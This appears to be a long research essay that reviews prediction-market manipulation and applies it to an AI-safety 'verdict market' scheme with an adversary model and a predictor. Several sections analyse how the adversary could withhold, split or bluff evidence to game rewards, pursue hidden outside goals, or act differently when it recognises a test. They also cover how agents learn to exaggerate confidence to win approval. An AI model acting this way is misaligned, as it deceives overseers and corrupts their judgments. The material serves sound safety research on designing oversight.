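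On the afternoon of election day, this trader had standing offers to buy tens of thousands of Romney contracts at prices just below 30% and to sell tens of thousands of Obama contracts at just over 70%. Nobody could push Obama's price much above 70% without buying everything he offered at that price. That evening Obama's price rose on Betfair, a British exchange, but hardly changed on Intrade. The trader spent more than $375,000 between 7:30 and 9 p.m. Eastern time to hold Intrade's price in place. He withdrew just as the polls closed in Colorado, the last swing state still voting. Intrade's price quickly jumped to match Betfair's.

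Other traders could see for months that Obama's price was 5 to 10 points lower on Intrade. They could have bought Obama contracts there and sold them on Betfair for a nearly certain profit, but they would have needed deposits at both exchanges and had to deal in British pounds. On election night, breaking through the barrier at 70% would have taken more than $100,000, and nobody could transfer that much to Intrade at short notice. So traders could tell from outside information that the price was false, but too few of them had enough money on the exchanges to correct it.

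Rothschild and Sethi think the trader was probably trying to make Romney's campaign look healthier to donors and voters. They can't rule out that he thought Romney was underpriced, although he could have bought the same bet more cheaply on Betfair. They think it unlikely that he was protecting investments elsewhere, because share prices did not respond to Obama's chances in a way that would have made the bet useful as insurance.

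### The French trader and Polymarket

In 2024 a French trader placed a similar but much larger bet, this time on a candidate who won. According to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026), he bet $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket, an exchange that records its trades on a public blockchain, and temporarily raised Trump's price.

Trump's victory doesn't show whether the trader was a manipulator or had good reason to think Trump was underpriced, because Trump could have won with a real chance of either 50% or 65%. Likewise, Romney's defeat doesn't prove that the 2012 trader was insincere.

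Bets this large were impossible in many of the older markets. Iowa capped each participant's stake at $500. Smart and colleagues built a computer simulation of an election market to find out how much money a trader needs to distort a price. The simulation has 100 ordinary traders and one "whale", a trader with far more money than the others. The ordinary traders regularly receive noisy but unbiased information about the race, while the whale's opinion never changes.

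In a simplified version of the model, each trader's order is proportional to her money multiplied by the difference between her opinion and the price. Let η be the true value, W the whale's opinion, m the market price and ρ the whale's share of all the money. Buying and selling balance when

(1 − ρ)(η − m) + ρ(W − m) = 0

which gives

m − η = ρ(W − η)

The error in the price equals the whale's share of the money multiplied by the error in its opinion. If the true value is 50% and a whale with 30% of the money thinks it is 70%, the price settles at 56%. The error lasts as long as the whale keeps its money and its opinion, but better-informed traders profit from it while it lasts. In the full simulations, a whale whose opinion was 10 points too high needed about 40% of the money in the market to cause a meaningful error.

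These results are more reassuring than the Manifold experiment, but the simulated traders have a big advantage because they keep receiving information about the race that the whale cannot influence. Smart and colleagues also tried letting them rely on the market price. Giving the price a small or moderate weight made little difference to how quickly it recovered, probably because new information kept arriving. When traders relied on the price alone, errors faded more slowly and the price began to swing back and forth.

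### When journalists quote a false price

A correction comes too late for anyone who has already acted on the false price. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, found 44,976 cases in 2024 and 2025 in which a Polymarket price moved by at least 5 points during heavy one-sided trading. In the days after such a move, news articles cited the market's odds about 33% more often than in the same market's ordinary weeks.

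This does not mean that manipulation produced the coverage. A court ruling or a candidate's bad debate could cause both the trading and the articles, and Ibrahim and Zaki did not try to identify the traders' motives. They did estimate how much trading usually accompanies a 5-point move:

| Prominence of the market | Typical trading behind a 5-point move | Share of moves cited within 7 days |
|---|---|---|
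| Least prominent fifth | $5,171 | 0.55% |
| Most prominent fifth | $56,927 | 6.93% |

Obscure markets are cheap to move, but journalists rarely quote them. Dividing the cost by the citation rate gives $0.7 million to $1 million of trading for each price move that journalists cite, at every level of prominence. This is an average, and a particular story may take much less. According to Rhode and Strumpf, the trader in the TradeSports attack of October 2004 got coverage in *The Wall Street Journal* with about $20,000. Ibrahim and Zaki point out that a manipulator can later resell the contracts, so the final cost may be much lower than the amount traded.

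News coverage could also weaken the correction. If an article repeats a false price and traders treat the article as independent evidence, they will become more confident in the false price. Ibrahim and Zaki did not measure this effect, but it is a reason to check where an outside forecast comes from before relying on it. For example, if Metaculus users copied their forecasts from Manifold, the Metaculus forecast would add no information to the Manifold price.

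### What could correct M

In most of these cases, traders corrected a false price faster when they had information that did not come from the price. They also needed enough money to act on it. M also needs a source of information that Adv has not chosen, but it does not need money, because training penalises every wrong prediction.

M is a language model that learns a great deal about the world before anyone trains it to predict verdicts, so it may recognise that an argument is false. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, M would be like a trader with an original opinion. But training rewards M for predicting H's verdict even when M has information that contradicts it, so a correction can happen only if independent information reaches H before the verdict.

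The simplest way to arrange this is to let H investigate. In the earlier software update example, H could run a new test instead of relying on Adv's account of the old ones. Checking every question would take a lot of work, and checking a random sample would correct M only partly. Suppose H would put the chance that the update is safe at 0.80 after reading a misleading argument, but at 0.10 after running the test. If H runs the test in one case out of five and M can't distinguish those cases, M's best prediction is the average verdict, 0.66. Developers could avoid this by training M only on the cases that H checked. M would then learn to predict 0.10, but it would have far fewer examples to learn from.

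Another option is to give H a second forecast, from a model that has studied the question without reading Adv's arguments. This forecast would serve as a comparison, as Betfair's prices did in 2012. H could then look more closely at questions where the two forecasts differ widely. The second model should not see M's answers, and it would need separate training because a copy of M would probably make the same mistakes.

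A second forecast works best when the evidence is available to both models. The difference between Betfair and Intrade was informative because traders on both exchanges could follow the same election news. If only Adv has seen a crucial document, the second model's forecast will differ from M's whether Adv describes the document honestly or lies about it. H would then need to see the document or find other evidence that Adv does not control.

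Developers could also measure the problem directly by repeating the Manifold experiment on M. They would insert an argument for "yes" in some randomly chosen transcripts and an argument for "no" in others, let Adv continue as usual, and compare M's final predictions. They could do this without knowing the right answers. If the two groups' predictions still differed after many more arguments, M's final prediction would depend partly on which argument the developers inserted.

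## Does an informed trader reveal what it knows or hold it back?

Outside evidence can correct M on some questions, but developers would want a verdict market mainly to learn what only Adv knows, so they need Adv to reveal it. A trader who plans ahead may do better by waiting or bluffing than by reporting honestly. Her best plan depends on how her information relates to everyone else's.

Chen and colleagues worked out when a trader profits more by revealing what it knows and when it profits more by holding it back. In their model, risk-neutral traders each receive one private piece of evidence, or signal, and take turns trading in an LMSR market. They all know how the signals relate to the outcome and to each other. In the shortest game where timing matters, Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again.

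### Evidence that overlaps

Suppose a market forecasts whether a factory used low-quality materials in a batch of products. A product has a 1% chance of breaking in its first month if the materials were good and a 10% chance if they were poor. Alice and Bob each own one product and know only whether their own has broken. Their signals are conditionally independent, which means that someone who already knew the quality of the materials would learn nothing more about Bob's product from hearing whether Alice's had broken.

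Say the two qualities are equally likely at the start, b is 100, and Alice's product has broken. Her belief that the materials are poor rises to 91%. The table shows her expected total earnings from her two moves if Bob assumes her first move reflects her true belief.

| Alice's first move | Expected profit from both moves |
|---|---|
| Honest: raise the price from 0.50 to 0.91 | 38.9 |
| Wait: leave the price at 0.50 | 37.8 |
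| Bluff: lower the price to 0.48, as if her product were intact | 37.6 |

Bluffing misleads Bob, and Alice profits from correcting him afterwards. But she would have earned more by reporting the breakage at once, because overlapping evidence is worth most to the trader who uses it first. If Bob's product has also broken, he can raise the price only from 0.91 to 0.99, for an expected profit of 6.3.

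Chen and colleagues prove that, for any finite number of traders and moves, prompt honesty is the only equilibrium if signals are conditionally independent and every signal changes a trader's belief by a different amount. In an equilibrium, no trader gains by changing strategy alone.

The proof relies on the telescoping sum. Alice's last move always brings the price to the best forecast given both signals, so the two traders' combined expected profit is fixed, and Alice maximizes her share by minimizing Bob's. When their evidence overlaps, she does this by being honest, because Bob then has the least to add. The advantage can be small, though, and in this example honesty raises Alice's expected profit by only 1.1 compared with waiting.

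### Evidence that traders must combine

The result reverses when the signals are independent of each other and jointly determine the outcome. Chen and colleagues give the example of an election, where each voter knows her own vote and the outcome depends on all the votes. They also analyse a simpler game in which Alice and Bob each see one fair coin flip, and the contract pays if both coins land heads.

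The price opens at 0.25. If Alice sees tails, she knows the contract will pay nothing, and with b = 100 she earns 28.8 by moving the price straight to 0. But if Bob expects her to be honest, she could instead raise the price to 0.50, as if she had seen heads, at a cost of 40.5. If Bob has heads, he will then raise the price to 1, and Alice can make an unlimited profit by moving it to 0. Bob would therefore be wrong to believe her every time, so prompt honesty is not an equilibrium.

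Chen and colleagues find an equilibrium for a version in which Alice's first move must either be honest or imitate the move she would make with heads. With fair coins, she bluffs a third of the time when she has tails. Bob allows for this and raises the price only to 0.75 when he has heads. Alice then loses 40.5 by bluffing but half the time earns 138.6, so she averages 28.8, the same as she would have earned by being honest.

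More generally, Chen and colleagues prove that revealing information promptly and honestly is not an equilibrium if signals are independent, each signal always affects the best forecast, and at least one trader moves more than once. The damage depends partly on whether the market has a known last move. In the three-move game, Alice has nothing to gain from hiding information on her final turn, so the last price is correct even after a bluff. In a market that could continue indefinitely, no equilibrium reveals everything in a finite number of trades. Chen and colleagues compare the bluffing to bargaining because the traders compete over how to divide the money the sponsor pays for their combined information.

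Conditional and unconditional independence can't both hold for informative signals, but many real questions fit neither description, and the proofs don't cover those.

### When one fact is worthless alone

In the most extreme case, Alice knows one random bit, Bob knows another, and the contract pays if the bits differ. Knowing one bit leaves the probability at 0.5, so an honest Alice has no reason to move the price. Bob learns nothing from her inaction and has no reason to move it either, so the price stays at 0.5 even though together they know the answer.

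If Alice announced her bit publicly, the price would still be 0.5 and she would earn nothing, while Bob could then move the price to 0 or 1 and collect 69.3. Each of them would therefore prefer the other to announce first.

Chen and colleagues measure this with a complementarity coefficient. They take what each trader would expect to earn by honestly moving first, add the two amounts, and divide by the total that honest trading would pay. A value above 1 means the signals are substitutes, so each makes the other less valuable. A value below 1 means they are complements, which are worth more together. Applying the formula to the three examples gives:

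| Question | Coefficient | What a trader who plans ahead does |
|---|---|---|
| Did the factory use poor materials? | 1.01 | Reports at once |
| Did both coins show heads? | 0.77 | Sometimes bluffs |
| Do the two bits differ? | 0 | Has nothing to gain from speaking first |

Adding a second informed trader may not fix a verdict market, because the effect depends on how the two traders' evidence is related. Competition should make both reveal their evidence sooner if it overlaps, but each may wait for the other if it is complementary. A single Adv that knows both bits does not need to wait, since it can state them together and keep the whole reward.

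### Making delay less attractive

As one remedy, Chen and colleagues propose a discounted market scoring rule, which multiplies each payment by a factor that shrinks as the market goes on. If Alice's second trade in the coin game pays half as much, she bluffs on only one in 15 tails.

They prove that, with discounting and two traders who have independent signals, the price approaches the best combined forecast at an exponential rate in every equilibrium. The proof excludes questions with a coefficient of zero. Discounting makes early profits more attractive, but in the two-bit case the first speaker has no early profit to make. In a verdict market, a discount would also reduce Adv's reward for a late rebuttal, and the scheme depends on rebuttals.

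Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, set a higher standard, under which honesty must be a trader's best choice even if other traders are manipulating the market. They derive three conditions for honesty in an ordinary market scoring rule:

- Traders report in a predetermined order.
- Each trader reports once and can influence the others only through that report.
- Each trader expects that taking account of other people's beliefs will not reduce her payoff.

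Chen and colleagues' traders can be honest without meeting the second condition, as the factory example shows. This is probably because everyone in that example knows how the signals are related and expects the others to be honest, whereas Ghoneim and Williamson's traders know nothing about each other. Ghoneim and Williamson also design markets that use extra payments to work without any of the three conditions, and they show that no cheaper design would work.

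Adv breaks the second condition because it writes one argument after another. Developers could come closer to meeting the condition by rewarding each argument separately, as if a different trader had written it, which per-step myopia is meant to do.

### Does splitting the evidence pay?

Christiano rejected the scheme in *How to buy a truth from a liar* because an informant could split his evidence to collect more payments. *AI safety via market making* acknowledges that the adversary model, Adv, might split its evidence for the same reason if it is non-myopic. Whether splitting increases the total reward depends on the reward formula.

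Suppose all of Adv's evidence points the same way and can move M from 0.50 to 0.80. Adv's reward is the absolute size of each move, so it earns 0.30 whether it makes a single argument or splits the evidence into three arguments that each move M by 0.10. Splitting would increase the total reward if Adv received a fixed amount for every change, however small. It would reduce the total if Adv received the square of each move, because three moves of 0.10 would earn 0.03 in total and one move of 0.30 would earn 0.09.

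The answer changes when Adv has evidence on both sides. Suppose it has ten arguments for "yes" and ten equally strong arguments against. M starts at 0.50, and one argument for "yes" moves it to 0.55. All ten move it to 0.88, since each argument has less effect as M approaches certainty. The table shows what Adv would earn under four reward formulas if M took every argument at face value. The "changes of answer" column counts payments under Grace's scheme, for a buyer who says "yes" whenever her belief is above one half.

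| How Adv presents the 20 points | Changes of answer | Absolute moves | Squared moves | Market scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten in favour, then ten against | 2 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0 |
| One at a time, alternating sides | 20 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0 |

Christiano was objecting to Grace's flat payment for each change of mind. His objection is strongest against that scheme, because the informant can turn two payments into 20 by alternating single points for and against. Even there, splitting up evidence that all favors one side earns nothing extra, because it can change a yes-or-no answer only once.

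Hubinger's absolute reward is less vulnerable. Adv gains 0.76 of the money by presenting the case for and the case against separately, and only 0.24 more by breaking each case into single points. Separating the two cases isn't necessarily harmful, because H still sees all 20 points.

A market scoring rule that pays Adv according to H's verdict would remove the incentive, because M starts and ends at 0.50 and the payments cancel however many times it moves in between. But the rule would give an Adv that plans ahead a reason to stop halfway. With b = 100, it would expect to earn 32.9 if it presented only the ten points in favour, leaving H at 0.88, and nothing if it presented all 20.

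### What happens once M expects the alternation

With enough training, M would learn to expect the other side's next point and stay at 0.50, so Adv could keep earning only by being unpredictable.

Suppose M expects H to end at either 0.20 or 0.80, with equal probability. Adv could move M straight to the final value with one decisive argument and earn 0.30. Or it could release a series of minor points, each equally likely to move M up or down, until M reaches one of the two values. Moves of 0.10 would take nine arguments on average and earn 0.90. Moves of 0.05 would take 36 arguments and earn 1.80. Halving the size of the moves doubles the reward, so Christiano's objection applies to Hubinger's formula after all, if Adv has enough small pieces of evidence on both sides and the run is long enough to use them.

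Squaring the moves would fix this. In the same example, one move of 0.30, nine moves of 0.10 and 36 moves of 0.05 all earn 0.09. In general, if M is trained well enough that its predictions are right on average at every stage, the expected sum of its squared moves equals the variance of H's verdict, no matter how Adv divides the evidence.

The squared reward would make one large misleading swing more attractive relative to several modest arguments. It also works less well early in training, while M still takes arguments at face value. At that stage, presenting ten points in favour and then ten against would earn 0.29, while presenting all twenty together would earn nothing.

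### Can training make Adv myopic?

Hubinger's solution is to keep the absolute reward and train an Adv that doesn't plan ahead. Developers have direct control over part of this. Reinforcement learning normally gives an action credit for later rewards as well as its immediate one, but developers can choose to count only the immediate reward. In the example with 20 points, this choice determines which opening argument training favours:

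| Adv's plan | Reward for the first argument | Reward for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate single points | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Present all ten points in favour, then all ten against | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Training will favour alternation if developers give the first argument credit for the whole run, but if they count only that argument's own reward, it will favour presenting everything on one side at once, which is what Hubinger wants.

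As Hubinger acknowledges, removing the incentive to plan does not guarantee that the resulting model never plans.

Hubinger says Adv should follow causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by its effects. Evidential decision theory also considers what the action would indicate about things it can't affect. He argues that an Adv following evidential decision theory could be deceptive even if it were myopic, meaning that it optimized only for its current argument. It might hold evidence back, reasoning that if it is the kind of model that does so, then M has probably trained against such a model and will be easier to surprise.

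Myopia stops Adv from releasing evidence slowly, but when evidence is complementary, it can also stop Adv from revealing the first part of a good argument. Suppose the answer depends on two bits, Adv knows both, and each argument has room for only one. Revealing the first bit leaves M at 0.50 and earns nothing. A planning Adv would reveal it anyway, because the second bit will then earn 0.50. A myopic Adv would instead choose any remark that moves M by 0.01, and H might never learn either bit.

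Longer arguments would help, because a myopic Adv with room for both bits would state them together and earn 0.50 at once. But longer arguments would also make per-step myopia harder to verify.

Developers could use these two situations to test whether a trained Adv plans ahead. If the evidence was balanced between the two sides, one that does would release it one point at a time. If two facts mattered only together and each argument had room for only one, it would state the first even though doing so earned no immediate reward. A myopic Adv would do neither. The test would catch an Adv that plans openly, but one that recognised the test could behave differently during it.

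### When insiders place their bets

Insider trading on prediction markets offers some evidence about when informed people act. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes several suspected cases on Polymarket. In the hours before the US-Israeli strike on Iran in February 2026, six newly created accounts bought "yes" contracts for as little as 10 cents, and together they made about $1.2 million when the market paid out. Similar episodes surrounded the release of Google's annual search rankings in December 2025, the announcement of Taylor Swift's engagement, the US operation in Venezuela and several OpenAI product launches.

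Someone who knows the date of a military strike already has the answer, so she doesn't need to wait for other traders' evidence. If others also know the date, competition should push her to trade sooner, since Chen and colleagues note that traders with the same information race to profit from it first. An insider without rivals can take more time.

The type of contract can make waiting more profitable. Nechepurenko finds that the documented cases consistently involve questions of the form "Will this event happen by a certain date?" The price of "yes" on such a contract tends to fall as the deadline approaches and nothing happens. Suppose the market puts the chance of a strike within 30 days at 30%, with the same risk every day. After 20 quiet days, the chance of a strike in the remaining ten is 11%. An insider who knows from the start that the strike will come on day 21 makes $2.33 per dollar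 spent if she buys at 30 cents on the first day, and about $8 if she waits until day 20 and buys at 11 cents. While she waits, anyone relying on the market price becomes steadily more confident that there will be no strike.

Still, a late purchase doesn't prove that the buyer was holding back. The people behind the six accounts may have learned of the strike only hours before it happened. To tell the difference, an investigator would need to know when each trader learned of the strike, and public trading records don't show that.

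Larger studies don't settle the question either. According to Nechepurenko, Mitts and Ofir (2026) screened more than 210,000 pairs of accounts and markets on Polymarket. They estimated that suspicious traders made about $143 million in unusual profits over two years, and found that 69.9% of flagged trades were winners. These figures suggest that informed trading is common. But Mitts and Ofir flagged trades based on both profitability and timing before the event, so their sample can't show how long insiders usually wait.

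Nechepurenko proposes a more direct measure called the Information Leakage Score, which is the share of a market's total price movement that happens before the first public news of the event. For example, if a price starts at 10 cents, reaches 40 cents just before the news and ends at $1, the score is a third. A high score would suggest that informed traders had already revealed much of what they knew.

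The score performed poorly in a trial on 725 markets. Nechepurenko used each market's resolution time to estimate when the news broke, and the scores did not distinguish these markets from a comparison group. The scores also changed when he shifted that estimate. He concludes that investigators need to look at the behaviour of individual accounts as well as prices.

Another problem is that his comparison markets, where he considers insider trading unlikely, include markets on election polls as well as sports and weather. A polling company knows its results before it publishes them, so its staff could have the kind of short-lived advantage that the score is meant to detect.

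The known cases may also give a misleading impression of when insiders trade, because new accounts that make large, profitable bets hours before a surprise attract attention. An insider who bought small amounts over several weeks from an old account would be much harder to notice.

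## What happens when the trader gains from the price itself?

An insider who waits for a better moment to trade is trying to profit only from the trades. The vaccine maker in the flu market also profits from the price itself, because a forecast of a bad season increases vaccine sales. Whether an outside incentive like this leads to a false price depends first on how much money the trader would lose by creating one.

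### What a false price costs

In an LMSR, a trader who believes the probability is q but enters r gives up, on average,

b × [q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r))]

The table shows this cost for a trader who believes the probability is 0.5, including the 22.3 from the earlier example. If nobody trades after her, she gains by setting a false price whenever that price is worth more to her than it costs to set.

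| Price she enters | b = 10 | b = 100 | b = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 20.4 |
| 0.70 | 0.9 | 8.7 | 87.2 |
| 0.80 | 2.2 | 22.3 | 223.1 |
| 0.90 | 5.1 | 51.1 | 510.8 |
| Sponsor's maximum loss | 6.9 | 69.3 | 693.1 |

The sponsor can make lies more expensive by raising b, but the sponsor's own maximum loss grows by the same factor.

Small lies cost the trader very little. Moving the price 10 points from the truth costs about four times as much as moving it 5 points, so a trader whose gain rises steadily with the price will always exaggerate at least a little. If each percentage point is worth 0.4 to her, her best price is about 0.60 when b is 100 and about 0.51 when b is 1,000. A trader who gains only if the price reaches 0.80 stays honest if reaching it is worth 20 to her, but moves the price straight to 0.80 if it is worth 25.

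Real markets can also be cheap to distort. Ibrahim and Zaki estimate that a 5-point move on Polymarket typically accompanies $21,773 of net trading. The median ranges from $6,800 for culture markets to $110,183 for sports. But someone who spends $21,773 pushing a price from 50 to 55 cents pays about 52.5 cents on average for contracts worth 50, so she expects to lose only about $1,000.

### When everyone knows about the incentive

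A later trader can give less weight to a suspicious price. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen and colleagues study a short game with two traders, Alice and Bob. Each has either good news, which makes the event more likely, or bad news.

1. Alice moves the LMSR price once.
2. Bob sees her price and moves it once.
3. The market closes, and Alice receives an outside payment that rises with Bob's final price.
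4. The outcome becomes known, and the market pays both traders.

Both traders know all the probabilities and the terms of Alice's outside payment. Each trades only once, so neither can gain by waiting. Bob has no outside incentive, so he enters his honest belief, based on his own news and what he infers about Alice's news. Alice can therefore raise the final price only by convincing Bob that her news is good.

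The table gives the probabilities in their numerical example. The amounts below are 100 times theirs, so that b is 100 as before and Alice receives 1 for each percentage point of the final price.

| Alice's news | Her honest price | Correct final price if Bob has good news | Correct final price if Bob has bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Bad | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0 |

Suppose Bob believed whatever Alice's price implied. If Alice had bad news, she could still enter 0.64, the price that implies good news. She would lose 2.1 by doing so, but Bob's final price would then be 10 points too high whatever his own news, which would earn her 10. Bob knows this, so he can't take a price of 0.64 as proof of good news.

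Alice can still prove that she has good news by entering a price above her honest one. If her news is bad, entering 0.747 costs her 10, which is the most she could gain from fooling Bob. If her news is good, the same price costs her only 2.8, because the event is more likely to happen and she loses less by entering a high price. In one equilibrium, called a separating equilibrium, Alice enters 0.747 with good news and 0.54 with bad news. Bob can then tell which news she has, and the final price reflects everything both traders know. But when her news is good, anyone who relied on the price before Bob traded would be misled, because 0.747 is about 11 points above what Alice believes.

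Chen and colleagues compare this to the economist Michael Spence's model of education, in which able workers get degrees to prove their ability to employers. Degrees work as proof because studying is easier for able workers than for others.

Chen and colleagues prove that a separating equilibrium exists in this LMSR game exactly when the highest price Alice would be willing to enter with good news is at least as high as the highest she would enter with bad news, assuming in each case that the price would convince Bob her news was good. In the example, these limits are 0.827 and 0.747, so the condition holds. It always holds if Alice's news tells her nothing about Bob's, because she then has the same amount to gain from convincing him whether her news is good or bad.

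A trader may be unable to prove that her news is good if she would gain more from being believed when it is bad. In another of the paper's examples, the event is certain if both traders have good news and very unlikely otherwise, and their news usually conflicts. If Alice has bad news, she expects Bob to have good news, so a successful lie would raise the final price from almost 0 to 1. If she has good news, she expects Bob to have bad news, so convincing him would barely change the price. When their news agrees only 2% of the time, Alice would move the price as high as 0.66 to convince Bob if her news is bad, but only to 0.12 if it is good. She therefore can't use any price to prove that her news is good.

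Even when a separating equilibrium exists, the traders may not reach it. The first example also has a pooling equilibrium, in which Alice moves the price to 0.64 whatever her news, so Bob learns nothing from her. He would take any other price as a sign of bad news, so she has no reason to change. Chen and colleagues give several reasons to favour separating equilibria. One is that they maximise the traders' combined payoff when the outside payment rises in proportion to the price or faster. But in this example Alice does better by pooling. Her average outside payment is the same in both equilibria, and she loses 0.2 on average by distorting the price when pooling, compared with 2.5 in the separating equilibrium.

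### When nobody is sure about the incentive

Suppose Bob knows only that Alice might have an outside payment. If she doesn't have one, she will enter 0.64 when her news is good, because raising the price to 0.747 would cost her 2.8 and gain her nothing. In a separating equilibrium, Bob would therefore have to treat 0.64 as good news. But then if Alice had the outside payment and bad news, she would also enter 0.64, spending 2.1 to gain 10. Chen and colleagues prove that no equilibrium can separate these two cases once the outside incentive is large enough to make the imitation worthwhile. In the example, a payment of 0.21 per percentage point is enough.

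A rare incentive to lie does little harm to the average forecast, but when Alice has one, she deceives Bob almost completely. Suppose Alice has the outside payment one time in 100 and always enters 0.64 when she does. Bob will be 99.9% sure that a price of 0.64 means good news. When she is lying, the final price is 10 points too high, just as it would be if he had never suspected anything.

Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, study a more extreme manipulator, who wants the highest possible price and doesn't care how much she loses in the market. They imagine an assistant professor, soon to be considered for tenure, who trades in a market on how many citations her own paper will receive. Her best strategy when she trades first depends on what the other trader suspects:

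- If he knows that she is a manipulator, he ignores her trade.
- If he has no suspicion, she imitates an honest trader with the best possible news.
- If he thinks she might be a manipulator, she varies between imitating the best news and slightly less good news, since the very best news may be too rare to be believable.

Ignoring a known manipulator costs nothing here because, unlike Alice, she has no information.

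### An AI trader whose aims are unknown

A trader model, Adv, would have an outside incentive if it had a goal that depended on how people used the answers of the market model, M. For example, its goal might be to get people to install a particular software update that M will later assess. Developers who couldn't rule this out would be in the same position as Bob when he is unsure about Alice. An Adv without such a goal has no reason to give up reward to prove that it lacks one, and an Adv with such a goal can make the same arguments as an Adv without one.

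Developers could also create an outside incentive by accident. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that must report high enough confidence to get approval before acting. The agents receive a quadratic score for accurate confidence and a further reward for acting with approval. If the approval threshold is fixed, agents do best by exaggerating whenever the reward for approval exceeds the accuracy penalty for reaching the threshold.

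An agent doesn't have to plan this deception. Lovén and colleagues prove that a common training method pushes an honest agent towards exaggeration under certain conditions, including that the agent's reports vary symmetrically around their average. They also tested five predictions by selecting the best-scoring of several answers from a language model. The experiment confirmed all five, and the results held in two more model families. This supports their account of what the rewards favour, but it is weaker evidence of what training would produce, because the experiment only selected among finished answers.

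The comparison with Alice is imperfect because training can change what Adv aims for, whereas a vaccine maker's outside profits don't depend on how the market pays. If Adv repeatedly gives up reward to pursue another goal, training will tend to remove that behaviour. The goal could still survive if pursuing it rarely reduces Adv's reward, or if Adv pursues it only in situations that don't come up in training.

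M also has an advantage over Bob, who sees only one trade, because it can learn Adv's habits over many runs. M needs more runs to detect a smaller bias. By Lovén and colleagues' formula, about 600 observations are enough to detect a 10-point exaggeration with a 5% chance of either kind of error, and about 2,400 for a 5-point one. But Lovén and colleagues compare stated confidence with actual successes, while M sees only the human judge's verdicts. An Adv that lied only on rare, important questions would also leave little evidence.

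Alice's high price is convincing because it costs her more when her news is bad. But Adv's reward is never negative, so it faces no extra penalty for making an extreme claim when the claim is false. If Adv can move M by 0.20 in either direction, even a tiny outside incentive will determine which argument it writes.

### Offsetting the incentive

A sponsor who knows exactly what a trader stands to gain can offset that gain. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops payments that, when added to an expert's own stake, give her the same incentives as a proper scoring rule. In the example with Alice, the sponsor could charge her 1 for each percentage point of the final price. Huang and Shoham object that the sponsor must know the expert's stake and be able to pay enough to offset it. No payment will work on someone who doesn't care about losing money in the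 market.

A supervisor who knows the agent's stake can also leave the incentive in place and set a higher threshold. Suppose a supervisor wants to approve only actions with at least a 70% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.04 to the agent in units of its quadratic score. Lovén and colleagues show that the supervisor should require a stated confidence of 90%. An agent that believes 75% will claim 90%, because the exaggeration lowers its expected score by only 0.15², or 0.0225. An agent that believes 65% would lose 0.0625, so it reports honestly and the supervisor rejects the action. The supervisor approves the right actions even though some of the reports are false. But if approval is worth more than 0.09, no threshold can separate the good actions from the bad ones, because some agents that believe less than 70% will claim 100%.

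Lovén and colleagues also suggest having one model act and another report the confidence, with the second rewarded only for accuracy. A verdict market already does something similar, since M's loss depends only on predicting H. But their solution assumes the reporting model has as much information as the acting one. M gets some of its information from Adv, so Adv's incentive can still affect M's answers.

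### Limiting each move

Huang and Shoham propose a remedy that doesn't require anyone to identify the manipulator. Traders take turns over several rounds, and each trade may move the price only up to a fixed limit. If the limit is 5 points, a trader who moves the price by only 2 has reached the price she wants, which reveals her information. A trader who uses the full 5 points may want to go further. The manipulator wants an extreme price, so she will usually still be moving the price after the honest traders have finished. The market therefore stops when all but one of the traders have fully revealed their information.

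Simulations tested this with two to four traders and 50 different limits, varying how good the honest traders' news tended to be. The best limits cut the error to as little as 10% of what it was without early stopping. In two-trader markets with a small enough limit, the manipulator was typically the last to finish more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% with no limit. In the remaining cases, stopping early made almost no difference to the price.

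Trade limits have several drawbacks. The number of rounds needed to reach a final price grows exponentially as the limit shrinks, although the best limits often needed fewer than ten. A limit that is too small can let the manipulator influence the price before the honest traders have revealed anything. The method also works less well when honest traders tend to have very good news, because they then look like manipulators.

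The simulations assume that honest traders are myopic and don't suspect manipulation. The simulated manipulator always imitates the best possible news, but a manipulator who understood the stopping rule might imitate more moderate news and finish early. In a verdict market, developers could limit how far each argument moves M, but there would be no honest traders to finish first and show them when to stop.

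### When the price chooses the action

A trader can profit from a false price even with no outside incentive if the price determines what happens next. In 2005 and 2006, GE Energy ran a market in which employees traded on new technology ideas, and the ideas with the highest average prices over the last five days received research funding. This was a decision market, which is a market whose prices guide a choice. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the simplest version, where the organiser always picks the action with the highest predicted chance of success.

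Only the chosen action produces an outcome to score, a difficulty that *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains. Suppose a company will launch whichever of two products has the higher price and will cancel all bets on the other. Product A's price is 0.80, which is correct. Product B's price is 0.30, but a trader knows it should be 0.60. If she corrects B's price, the company still launches A, and she earns nothing. If she also pushes A's price down to 0.55, the company launches B, and with b = 100 she expects to earn 19.2. She loses nothing on her false bet on A because the company cancels it.

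According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that in some decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision may still gain by causing a worse choice.

The standard solution gives every action some chance of being taken and divides each payment by that chance. Suppose the company launches the lower-priced product one time in 20 and multiplies payments on it by 20. The trader's expected payment for correcting B is 19.2 whichever product is the favourite, and a false price for A now costs her 13.8.

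| What the trader enters | Company always launches the favourite | Company launches the other product one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The true probabilities: A at 0.80, B at 0.60 | 0 | 19.2 |
| A false price for A: A at 0.55, B at 0.60 | 19.2 | 5.4 |

To keep the trader honest, the company has to launch the worse product 5% of the time, which reduces its average chance of success from 80% to 79%. That may be acceptable for a product launch but not for an action that could cause a disaster. Making the bad choice rarer also makes the payments more extreme. The trader could lose 1,119 on a failed launch of B if the company launches B one time in 20, and about 56,000 if it launches B one time in 1,000. The method also assumes that traders are myopic and don't care which action the company takes, so it wouldn't stop GE's employees from promoting their own ideas.

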